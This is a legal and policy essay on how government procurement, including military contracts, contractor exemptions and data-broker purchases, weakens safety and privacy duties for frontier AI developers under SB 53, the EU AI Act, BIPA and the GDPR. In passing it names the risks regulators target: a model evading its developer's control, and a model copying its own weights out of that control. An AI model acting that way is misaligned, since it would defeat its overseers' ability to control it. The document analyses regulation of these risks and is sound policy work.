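# Government procurement as a loophole in AI safety obligations on developers

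## Developers' safety duties and how governments buy AI models

A frontier model is a general AI model at or near the limit of current capability, and a frontier developer is a company or person that trains one. Lawmakers in California and the European Union now place safety duties on frontier developers, in addition to promises the companies had already made and much older rules about paying for harm. Governments also buy models from these companies through procurement, the purchase of goods and services under contract and under special rules. Several of the safety duties are weaker or do not apply when the customer is a government, above all a military or intelligence agency. Critics call this a loophole. Whether that criticism is fair depends on what duties developers have and on how a model gets from its developer to a soldier or a civil servant.

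### What a frontier developer owes

Two statutes contain most of the binding duties. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. It targets extreme risks, meaning single incidents in which a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

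The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks and fit into many products) with "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. EU law presumes that a model is capable enough for this class once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. This threshold is a tenth of California's.

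| Duty | California, SB 53 | EU, Article 55 | Other origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for severe risks | Large developers set their own risk thresholds and assessments, then must follow them | Model evaluation, including deliberate attempts to make the model fail | Promise; contract |
| Publishing a safety framework | Large developers must publish one and review it yearly | None | Promise |
| Reporting incidents | 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" | Contract |
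| Securing the model | The framework must cover protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Promise; contract |
| Limiting uses | Developers must disclose general restrictions but need not have any | Indirect, through a duty to mitigate systemic risks that stem from use | Usage policy; contract |
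| Paying for harm | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with no compensation for victims | None | Tort law |

California's legislators left large developers to set their own safety tests. Each developer must publish a safety framework, which sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and limit those risks, and it can be penalised for breaking those rules. It can also rewrite them, provided it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a new version of its framework in February 2026, during a public dispute with the Pentagon. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) describes the new guardrails as lower and more broadly worded. The EU duty is stricter as written, because evaluations have to follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art.

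The US federal government relies on a voluntary arrangement, set up by an executive order of June 2026, for early access to some frontier models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order authorises no mandatory licensing or clearance before release. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to the Commerce Department for security testing.

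Limits on use have the least basis in statute. They come mostly from a developer's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models. The policy binds a customer only through a contract, and neither statute expressly requires a developer to forbid uses such as domestic surveillance. Because a contract can leave these limits out, this duty is the most open to negotiation.

Compensation for harm is mainly a matter of tort law, the largely judge-made law under which injured people sue whoever wrongfully injured them. SB 53 gives victims of an AI accident no new claim, because only California's Attorney General can collect its penalties for safety violations. But the act does not limit remedies under existing law, so victims keep any claims they had before.

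### How a model reaches a public customer

The simplest way for an agency to buy an AI model is to contract directly with the developer. The US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made direct awards to four frontier developers in July 2025. An agency can also buy access through a cloud provider, which hosts the model in its own data centres and often already has a government contract. A third option is to buy a finished AI system with the model built in from an integrator such as Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts. In announcing the 2025 awards, CDAO (2025) also listed several platforms through which military staff could already use commercial models, including Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies.

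Claude reached the Pentagon by two of these routes at once. *Military AI Policy by Contract*, by the procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026), recounts that Anthropic had a direct agreement worth up to $200 million, while Claude was separately available through Maven on classified networks, the closed government networks for secret information. The route matters for safety terms because, when an integrator supplies the model, the developer's restrictions may be in a private commercial agreement with the integrator, and they reach the military user only if each contract in the chain includes them.

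Control over the servers matters as much as the contract terms. OpenAI says that its Pentagon deployment runs only in the cloud, that it operates the filters that screen the model's use, and that its security-cleared staff stay involved. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection available, because a filter can stop a forbidden use as it happens, while a contract claim takes months or years. A developer whose model runs inside another company's platform may have no such filter to operate.

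### Ordinary contracts and "other transactions"

Most US federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook that supplies standard clauses and a procedure for disputes. Even under these rules, the government has special powers to end a contract for its own convenience or order changes to the work. A contractor that objects must usually keep performing and seek money afterwards.

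An "other transaction" agreement is a binding contract outside that rulebook. Congress first allowed the military's research agency, DARPA, to use such agreements in 1989, and later extended the power to the whole department and to prototypes and production. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, describes the two sides as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". The word "prototype" is broad enough to take in a new military application of commercial technology, so a model already on public sale can qualify. The department must also meet one of four conditions:

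- at least one nontraditional defence contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- industry and government share the cost;
- a senior procurement official approves the deal because of exceptional circumstances.

An AI company should have little trouble qualifying as a nontraditional contractor, since GAO counts even Microsoft as one. The department can move to production without a new competition if it awarded the prototype agreement competitively and the prototype succeeds. Spending through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, and in March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for the Pentagon's software acquisition programme.

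The FAR was never a set of AI safety rules, and the loss of oversight that GAO documents when agencies leave it chiefly concerns costs and missing data. The effect on safety is indirect. With no default terms, the parties have to negotiate every protection, including any procedure for resolving disputes, and outsiders cannot use the FAR to infer what an unpublished agreement contains. They can at least learn that the agreement exists, because officials must report prototype and production agreements in a federal database, according to DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Pentagon's training university for buyers.

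### Civil agencies, police, armed forces and intelligence services

The EU's exemption for government AI depends on the system's purpose, while California's depends on the customer. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security use, whoever uses them. The Act still covers police work and, according to its *Recital 24*, systems that a company sells for both excluded and other purposes. In California, only contracts with the federal government can override SB 53. The law therefore treats a contract with the Department of Agriculture the same as one with the Army, and gives no exemption for a contract with a city police department.

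Some agencies fall into more than one of these categories. The National Security Agency is an intelligence service inside the Defense Department, and OpenAI says its Pentagon deal does not cover that agency without a new agreement. The FBI is both a police force and a domestic intelligence service. The national security exemption in President Biden's 2023 rules for federal AI use covered significant parts of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, according to Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*. Homeland Security was already using secret algorithms to pick out travellers for extra scrutiny.

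Public buyers can also ask developers for more than the law requires, so procurement can strengthen safety duties as well as weaken them. The law firm Pillsbury reports that California's governor signed an order in March 2026 that uses the state's purchasing power to shape how companies develop and monitor AI systems.

### Four ways a sale can weaken a duty

A scope exclusion removes certain purposes, bodies or activities from a statute's coverage, as the AI Act does for national security. The developer has no duties under that statute for the excluded product, so a regulator has no breach to investigate.

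Some safety duties apply unless a government contract overrides them. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. US courts apply a related idea to tort claims, sometimes excusing a contractor that built what the government specified. The size of the loophole then depends on the contract wording that the government and the developer agree between themselves.

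A developer can also waive a duty, most easily one it placed on itself. It can write an exception for public customers into its usage policy, or supply a government-specific model that refuses fewer requests. It can also accept an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use the model for anything the law allows, even if the usage policy prohibits it. None of this requires legislation, and a large customer can insist on it.

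The last possibility is that the duty applies in full but outsiders can't check whether the developer meets it. *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) contrasts this with civilian life, where judges notice legal citations that chatbots invented and job applicants sue over biased hiring tools. Military secrecy keeps the data from independent evaluators. If something goes wrong, the state secrets privilege (the government's power to withhold sensitive evidence from a court) and limits on suing the government can keep the failure out of court. Even the developer can see only what its customer allows it to see on a classified network.

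All four matter most for a version that only the government receives. They matter less for a model that is also sold to the public, because the developer still has to test it and report on it for the sake of its other customers.

### Escape or deliberate choice

Critics use the word "loophole" because they expect governments to stretch the exclusions. *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), which a Slovenian campaign group wrote for the European digital rights network EDRi, gives the example of authorities who put a protest under AI surveillance and cite national security to avoid the Act's stricter rules for police. The group accepts that the EU treaties reserve national security to the member states, but denies that this calls for a complete exclusion. In the United States, contributors to Just Security made a similar argument against a "two-tiered approach". They wanted the same baseline rules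 for every agency, with narrow, public modifications where a specific security need justifies them.

Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, argues that a company that deploys a bad AI tool faces lawsuits and loses customers, but when a military tool fails, taxpayers or civilians near the battlefield bear the consequences. Competition with other states also rewards whoever adopts first. On this account, the exclusions remove safety rules from the sector where other pressures towards caution are already weakest.

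Defenders reply that these gaps are deliberate. In Recital 24, the EU's legislators explain that national security is the sole responsibility of the member states and has its own operational needs, and that public international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force. California's lawmakers amended SB 53 to add exemptions, and a California Assembly analysis lists "lawful activity of the federal government" among them. A commentary in War on the Rocks raises the strategic question of whether policymakers should bind themselves to stricter standards if AI could give their adversaries a decisive advantage in war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objects to developers' own restrictions on democratic grounds. In remarks quoted by Lawfare, he says the Pentagon will not let any one company dictate policies beyond what Congress has passed.

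The defenders are right about the intent of the statutes, but their case is weaker on what replaces the excluded rules. The laws of war govern how armed forces fight. They don't plainly require a developer to test a model for loss of control before delivering it, or to protect its weights from theft. Sullivan would like those laws to cover design and development, at least for high-stakes operations, and says this would mean intervening earlier than governments have so far. Sullivan also doubts that civilian rules would work if legislators extended them unchanged to the military, because those rules rely on slow adoption and outside review. That is a fair objection to copying the civilian rules, but it hardly justifies having no rules at all.

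The EU exclusion may matter less in practice than critics suggest. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) points out that a supplier with both police and security customers would have to build two versions of its system to benefit from the exclusion, which might not be profitable.

Michael's argument fits some of the gaps much better than others. If elected legislators should decide, there is good reason to respect an exclusion they voted for, but that reason doesn't cover a waiver that a company and an agency agreed to in private. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, complains that "ad hoc haggling" now sets the rules for military AI, an arrangement Congress never chose.

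## Exemptions for government contractors in privacy law

Privacy law has made exceptions for government work for much longer than AI law has. The EU's 1995 data protection directive excluded state security, and Illinois included a contractor exemption in its 2008 biometric privacy statute, while California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The older exemptions have had time to result in lawsuits, settlements and changes in business practices, so they offer some evidence of what happens when a company has fewer obligations to the public because its customer is a government.

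### The contractor exemption in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers fingerprints, face scans and similar identifiers. A company that holds them must publish a policy on how long it keeps them, and it generally needs a person's informed written consent to collect them or pass them on. People can sue a company that breaks these rules and claim fixed damages. The duties apply only to a "private entity", which the Act defines to exclude state and local agencies.

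Section 25(e) also exempts any "contractor, subcontractor, or agent of a State agency or local unit of government" from the Act "when working for" that agency or unit. The exemption removes every duty in the Act without replacing any of them.

The Appellate Court of Illinois (2022) first interpreted Illinois's exemption for government contractors in *Enriquez v. Navy Pier*, a suit over a fingerprint time clock. The company that runs Chicago's Navy Pier existed only to do a job that a public body had handed over to it, so the court readily found it exempt. Companies with both public and private business are harder to classify. Some argued that "when" in the exemption means "during the period in which", so that any active government contract would exempt everything they did. One Illinois trial judge accepted a version of this argument in 2023.

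Most judges have rejected a blanket exemption for government contractors. The railway company Union Pacific scanned truck drivers' fingerprints at its Chicago freight terminals and claimed it was exempt because it also had contracts with Illinois public bodies. One of these was a six-month job in 2017 to improve a level crossing in Steeleville, more than 300 miles from the terminals. In *Ernest Payton, et al. v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois called it absurd that this job could excuse the fingerprinting. The judge required a connection between the violation and the government work, pointing out that legislators who wanted a blanket exemption could have ended the exemption clause before "when working for".

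The Illinois Appellate Court reached the same result in *Thomas v. Cornerstone Services, LLC* in April 2026. Cornerstone provides services for people with disabilities and received more than $23 million a year from the state, at least 60% of its revenue. A former employee alleged that it had passed staff fingerprint data to a payroll company without consent. The court held that a contractor can use the exemption even if it also has private customers, but only for violations within the scope of its government contract. Cornerstone had warned that this limit would be unworkable because contractors would have to divide their workforce into exempt and non-exempt parts. The judges noted that a company could avoid the problem by complying with the Act, for example by asking for consent.

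Contractors also have to prove that they qualify. A graduation photography company tried to have a suit over students' "faceprints" dismissed by arguing that it might be a contractor. Bloomberg Law's *GradImages Stuck With Biometric Data Suit From Illinois Students* (2025) reports that a federal court ruled that the company would have to establish contractor status later, as a defence, and that the students did not have to disprove it in their complaint.

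It is still unclear whether the exemption covers work for the federal government. Its wording mentions only state agencies and local units of government. Union Pacific had also carried shipments for the Postal Service and the Department of Defense, but the judge in *Payton* postponed that question until the parties had gathered more evidence. *Union Pacific Gets OK To Challenge BIPA Exemption Denial* (Wood, 2025) reports that the judge later allowed the company to ask a federal appeals court whether the exemption depends on the scope of the contract.

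### Who could still buy Clearview's face search

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. Plaintiffs say it copied more than three billion photographs from the internet and computed a numerical description of each face, so customers can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of that person. Nobody in the database had consented. Lawsuits under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) began in January 2020.

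Clearview AI responded by dropping its private customers. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020), it told a federal court that it was cancelling every account not held by law enforcement or another government body, along with every account based in Illinois. Clearview presented this as a voluntary business decision, but it invoked section 25(e) in the same document, and a company that sells only to governments has a much better claim to be a government contractor. Law Street Media's *Clearview AI Opposes Preliminary Injunction in Biometrics Lawsuit* quotes it as arguing that it "currently operates solely as an agent or subcontractor of governments".

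The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several other groups brought their own case in May 2020 and settled it two years later. The terms are in the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022).

| Possible customer | Position after May 2022 |
|---|---|
| Private companies and individuals across the US | Permanent ban, except where BIPA's own exemptions apply or Clearview meets its consent rules |
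| Private companies in Illinois | Five-year ban, even where an exemption would apply |
| Illinois state and local agencies, including police, and their contractors in Illinois | Five-year ban, to May 2027 |
| Agencies of other states and their contractors | No restriction |
| Federal agencies and their contractors, including in Illinois | No restriction |
| Government employees acting outside their official role | Permanent ban |

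The settlement's terms are almost the reverse of the statute's. Section 25(e) most clearly protects companies that work for Illinois police, but Clearview agreed to stop serving those police for five years. Federal agencies, which the section does not mention, kept full access. The terms differ from the statute because the parties negotiated them. The judge made no finding on the merits, so the order does not establish that BIPA exempts federal contractors.

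The settlement also left open the more basic question of whether Clearview could meet the test in *Thomas*. The company would have to show that it was acting within the scope of a government contract when it collected a particular person's facial data. That looks difficult because Clearview built one database for all its customers, much of it before any given agency signed up. The ACLU case ended before a court had to decide this, and a federal judge approved a settlement of the class actions in 2025.

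The ACLU's *Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law* presents the outcome as a big win, and the settlement did close most of the private market to Clearview nationwide, based on one state's law. But Clearview's own announcement, in Jotup's *Clearview AI Settles ACLU Illinois Lawsuit Confirming Continuity of Business*, stresses that its business with government agencies would not change. In Security Management's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI's Overall Business*, Adam Schwartz, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, concludes that privacy laws must also ban government use of face recognition, including through private contractors.

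Federal agencies have bought steadily since then:

- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) spent nearly $4 million, partly to investigate people it believes assaulted its officers, according to 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition*.
- Customs and Border Protection put Clearview licences into its National Targeting Center and Border Patrol intelligence units in 2026, as Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* describes.
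- An Army special forces command bought five licences for $78,750, with options that run to March 2030, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI contract links Army Special Forces to wider intelligence ecosystem*.
- The Bureau of Indian Affairs had Clearview in operation months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations, as Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found.

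An agency's internal rules can limit such tools where a statute doesn't, but they are easier to change. The Department of Homeland Security issued a directive on face recognition in September 2023 and removed the text from its website in February 2025. Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* reports that the staff of a federal privacy board pointed out that the department had deleted the text and had not clarified the directive's status.

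### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

The Illinois exemption releases a company from a duty it would otherwise owe. By contrast, when US agencies buy personal data from brokers, they avoid a limit on the government itself. The seller often had no duty to be released from, because the United States has no general federal privacy law.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history. Many phone apps and online advertising systems also record where a phone is, and brokers combine these records and sell access to them. Agencies that buy them argue that *Carpenter* concerns compelled disclosure and does not apply to a product on the open market.

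A 1986 statute on electronic communications forbids phone and internet companies to give customer records to the government without legal process, but lets them give records other than message contents to anyone else. A data broker can therefore obtain records that the company could not sell directly to the police, and the statute generally does not stop the broker from selling them to the police. The ACLU of Wisconsin's *AB-667/ SB-679* compares the practice to police handing a landlord an envelope of cash to get into a flat.

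These purchases are now routine. *Clearview stories* (Cushing and Masnick) describes a leaked document listing the tools available to ICE staff, including location data harvested from smartphones. In September 2026, ICE awarded a data and analytics contract to the information company Thomson Reuters. *ICE's $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems* (Kimery, 2026) connects the contract to the agency's screening and biometric systems. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) traces it to a contract from six years earlier that became a basic part of the department's surveillance.

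In January 2022, a panel of advisers gave the Director of National Intelligence a report on the intelligence agencies' data purchases, which the Director's office declassified in June 2023. The panel found that purchased data has real intelligence value but now includes sensitive information about nearly everyone, of a kind that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person. Under their rules, agencies still treated much of this data as ordinary public information. They also did not fully know what they were buying, so the panel's first recommendation was to catalogue the purchases.

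The report showed that internal limits can have some effect. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which received bulk phone location data, kept records from US devices separate and required special approval to search them. Staff had obtained that approval five times in two and a half years. But no court had imposed the procedure, and other agencies were free to adopt weaker ones.

Opponents of a ban on government purchases of personal data argue that it would be odd to forbid the government to buy what advertisers and foreign states can buy. This is a good argument for regulating data brokers as well, but a less convincing defence of the purchases, because the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest and deport people.

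### The legislation in late 2026

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data. Its first version, in 2021, also covered records that a broker had obtained illegitimately. Robertson reported in *Lawmakers propose ban on police buying access to Clearview AI* that its sponsors had Clearview in mind. The House passed the bill in 2024, but the Senate did not. Montana adopted a state version in 2025 with unanimous support, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin, but that law does not bind federal agencies.

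In Congress the proposal has become tied to a different surveillance power. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies compel US communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without individual warrants. Americans' messages to those foreigners end up in the same collection. Section 702 needs periodic renewal, which gives reformers a chance to attach other changes, and they used it three times in 2026:

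- The Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act incorporates the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. BillTrack50's *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026* (2026) lists it as in committee since 5 March.
- The Government Surveillance Reform Act would renew Section 702 and stop federal purchases of Americans' data from brokers, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Davidson, Wyden, and Lee Introduce Bipartisan FISA Reform Bill* (2026).
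- The SAFE Act would end purchases from brokers without a warrant, as one of its supporters explained in a Senate speech that GovInfo reproduces.

In April, Warren Davidson, a Republican congressman, also proposed a purchase ban as an amendment to the bill renewing Section 702 (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, *Davidson Introduces Amendment to FISA Reauthorization to Protect Americans' Data*, 2026). The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says Republican leaders refused to allow votes on any reforms. The House then voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that did not require a warrant to search for Americans' messages (Nextgov, *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension*, 2026). That renewal never became law. The House failed to pass another extension in June, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June for the first time since Congress created it in 2008.

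The surveillance continued after the law lapsed. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, explains in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) that a special court had already certified the programme until March 2027 and that the certification outlives the statute. In November three senior officials asked Congress to restore the law. Baratta reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) that supporters hoped to add it to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably insist on reforms, took its seats. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), that plan was unsettled on 18 November.

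Federal agencies can still buy Americans' data without a warrant. If Congress reauthorises Section 702 through the defence bill without conditions, reformers will lose their best chance for some time to change that. The gap also affects AI procurement, because an "any lawful use" contract term would let an agency use the AI to analyse data it had lawfully bought.

### The European exclusions

Article 2(2) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) excludes data processing for four kinds of activity: activities outside the scope of EU law, which include national security according to a recital; member states' work on the common foreign and security policy; purely personal or household activity; and the work of police, prosecutors and similar authorities in preventing and punishing crime.

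The Law Enforcement Directive, which the EU adopted alongside the GDPR in 2016, covers police work in place of the GDPR. It requires police to have a legal basis for processing data, to keep it secure and to submit to an independent regulator. They may process biometric data only where strictly necessary. A company that handles data on behalf of police needs a contract that binds it to their instructions, and it also has security duties. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor because officers had used Clearview's service without meeting the directive's standards.

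The directive also excludes national security, so no substitute EU rules cover it, though national law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply. Governments tried to extend the exclusion to private companies that they ordered to help, but the EU Court of Justice rejected this on 6 October 2020.

One case, *Privacy International*, concerned British orders that made telecoms companies send bulk records to the intelligence agencies. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what the messages said. The other, *La Quadrature du Net*, concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store such records on all their users. The EU treaties reserve national security to the member states, and the governments argued that anything done for that purpose was therefore outside EU law.

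The court looked at who was handling the data. When a state intercepts communications with its own equipment and places no duties on companies, EU rules on electronic privacy do not apply. When the state orders a company to store or transmit records, the company is processing personal data and remains subject to EU law. National security may justify a restriction on privacy, but a court can then review whether the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

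On that basis, the court held that EU law forbids orders to transfer everyone's records to intelligence agencies indiscriminately. But a state facing a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable may order everyone's records to be retained for a limited period, subject to independent review. This exception has proved broad in practice. In April 2021 France's highest administrative court accepted that the country faced such a threat, and the French government has renewed its retention order every year since.

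British tribunals have considered whether a supplier is exempt from privacy law when its customers are. The UK's data regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 under the UK's version of the GDPR. A tribunal cancelled the fine the next year because Clearview's customers were by then foreign police and security agencies, whose activities it considered outside the law's scope. In October 2025 a higher tribunal overturned that decision, holding that a private company does not escape the GDPR merely because it serves foreign states. It sent the case back for a decision on the fine itself.

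### What a narrow exemption needs, and how AI differs

The words "when working for" kept the Illinois exemption from covering whole companies, but it took 18 years to get a published appellate ruling on what they meant. A drafter could settle the question in the statute by limiting an exemption to acts that the government contract requires. The statute should also name the governments it covers, since it is unclear whether the Illinois exemption covers federal work. And it should address products that a supplier builds once and sells to many customers, such as Clearview's database or a frontier model, which a developer usually trains before any agency orders it.

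Europe's treatment of police shows that legislators can exclude an activity from a general law and still regulate it. The reasoning of the 2020 rulings will be harder to apply to the AI Act's military exclusion, because it depended on laws that regulate companies' own handling of data, while the exclusion applies regardless of what type of entity carries out the activity.

Privacy exemptions also respond to a conflict between legal duties and government work that is often missing in AI safety. Police can't ask a suspect for written consent before they search for a face, so a consent rule without exceptions would defeat some legitimate investigations. An army, however, gains nothing from a model that its developer has not tested for dangerous behaviour, or whose weights are easy to steal. Secrecy can justify changing who receives a safety report, but it is a poor reason to drop the testing.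 A stolen model could also harm people with no connection to the agency that bought it, whereas a face search mainly affects the person in the photograph.

Enforcement may be the most important difference. Judges had the chance to narrow section 25(e) because truck drivers and care workers knew their fingers had been scanned and had a right to sue. SB 53 gives private citizens no such right, and people outside a classified network might never learn of a safety failure on it. An unclear exemption in an AI safety law could therefore stay unclear much longer than Illinois's did.

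## The military and national security exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act leaves military, defence and national security uses of AI to the member states. The exclusion is in Article 2(3), and the legislators gave their reasons in Recital 24, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duties. Both concern AI systems, the products that companies build on a model, and neither mentions general-purpose models. The Act therefore has no explicit rule on whether a frontier developer that sells to a European army keeps its duties for the model.

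### The wording of Article 2(3)

The current text, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* gives it, has three parts:

- The Act does not apply to areas outside EU law and does not affect the member states' powers over national security, even where a state entrusts the work to a company.
- It does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" someone markets them, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively" for defence, military operations or national security. This holds "regardless of the type of entity" involved.
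- It does not apply to systems that nobody supplies in the EU if someone uses their output there exclusively for those purposes. An allied army could, for example, run a system on its own servers abroad and send the results to a European headquarters.

The phrase "where and in so far" makes the exclusion partial. It applies to an activity and does not permanently exempt a product. Image-analysis software that is outside the Act while an army uses it to find tanks can be covered when a planning office uses it to find unlicensed buildings.

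The EU AI Act's exclusion for systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes is harder for suppliers to meet than for users. Recital 24 keeps mixed-purpose products inside the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a company that offers remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for both police work and national security. The company has to comply with the Act, but an intelligence agency can use the same product without following the Act's rules for users. The Act also does not cover an army's military use of a system it has adapted from the civilian market.

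The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a contractor is treated the same as the agency that hires it. When an intelligence service pays a private operator to run live face recognition, the Commission considers that use excluded. The same wording can also leave public bodies subject to the Act. A defence ministry that uses AI to screen applicants for catering jobs is probably covered, because hiring cooks is not a military purpose.

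"National security" is the hardest term to apply. The Commission's guidelines use the EU Court of Justice's definition, which covers protecting the state's essential functions against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. Road safety and the running of the courts do not qualify. The Act also covers police work to protect public security, although that work may involve terrorism too. Verfassungsblog points out that the court distinguishes national from public security mainly by how serious and specific the threat is, which a supplier can't know when it brings a product to market.

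This gives governments some room to interpret the term broadly. The guidelines repeat the court's warning that a state cannot avoid EU law merely by citing national security, but they are not binding, and only the court can settle what the exclusion means.

### How national security entered the Act

The Commission's first draft, in 2021, excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. National governments wanted to exclude national security too. The scope was already in dispute by March 2022, when the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) proposed an amendment to clarify it. Negotiators for the governments, the European Parliament and the Commission settled the present wording in the final stage of talks, which ended in a political agreement in December 2023.

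According to Verfassungsblog, governments had already tried in 2021 to put an almost identical clause into a proposed regulation on electronic privacy, in response to the court's 2020 rulings on communications data. The regulation never became law.

The governments relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which reserves national security to the member states. The legislators cite it in Recital 24 to justify the whole exclusion, and for military and defence uses they also cite the treaty's chapter on common defence policy. The treaty supports some exclusion but does not show how wide it has to be. Article 4(2) also lists maintaining law and order among the states' essential functions, yet the EU regulates police AI.

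Verfassungsblog argues that the exclusion conflicts with the 2020 rulings because it also exempts private companies, and that the court's case law outranks the Act. A future judgment could therefore narrow the exclusion. Under the same rulings, EU privacy law still applies when a security system uses personal data that companies collected, so the exclusion does not free such a system from all EU rules.

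### Whether the exclusion reaches the model

The European Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act that a model is not an AI system on its own. It becomes part of one when someone adds components such as a user interface. The Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, who must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also meet the duties in Article 55.

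The wording of Article 2 provides a good argument that these duties still apply after a defence sale. Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems", whereas Article 2(6) excludes "AI systems or AI models" developed solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8), on testing before release, also names both. Article 2(1) lists the providers of general-purpose models separately from the providers of systems. The negotiators could therefore have named models in the military exclusion, but they did not. The EU left paragraph 3 unchanged when it amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026, but this is weak evidence because the amendments were mostly about simplifying compliance.

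The structure of the Act also supports reading the exclusion as covering AI systems but not the models inside them. Under Recital 97, the rules for models continue to apply when a model is part of a system, so a model can remain subject to the Act even if the system containing it is excluded. The Court of Justice also reads security exceptions to EU law strictly, which makes it less likely to extend the exclusion to models when the text mentions only systems.

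A government that wanted the model excluded could cite the opening words of Article 2(3), which protect member states' powers over national security against the whole Act and are not limited to systems. The Commission enforces the Act's duties on models through its AI Office, which can demand a model's technical documentation. If an army runs the model on a classified network, such demands could come close to exposing military secrets, and its government could argue that they interfere with its national security powers.

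The government could add that the reasons in Recital 24 also apply to models. It seems odd to exempt a complete targeting system but regulate the language model inside it. The 2021 draft contained no rules for general-purpose models, so the negotiators may have forgotten to update the military exclusion when they added those rules. But models were added to the two research exclusions in the same article, which makes an oversight harder to believe.

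The argument from national powers is better, but it applies only where a duty would interfere with what a state does, and most duties on model developers would not. A developer can test whether its model helps people build biological weapons, and protect the weights from theft, without learning anything about an army's operations.

A conflict is likely over incident reporting. The Commission considers that a developer must report serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, including cases where the model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. If such a breach happened on a classified network, the developer might not find out, or national secrecy law might forbid it from telling the AI Office. The most defensible reading is that the model duties continue after a defence sale, except where a developer could meet them only by revealing or controlling the military's activities.

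On this reading, the exclusion changes little for a model already on public sale in the EU, because the developer owes its duties for the model as a whole, whoever else buys it. The Commission also treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the main stage of training) as the same model. A developer that retrains its commercial model to refuse fewer military requests has therefore not created a new model under EU law, and its risk assessment should arguably cover the military version too.

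The Act covers only models on the EU market, so a sale to an army outside Europe is not covered even without the exclusion. For example, supplying an American model to the Pentagon does not place it on the EU market. The developer still has EU duties if it also sells that model to European customers.

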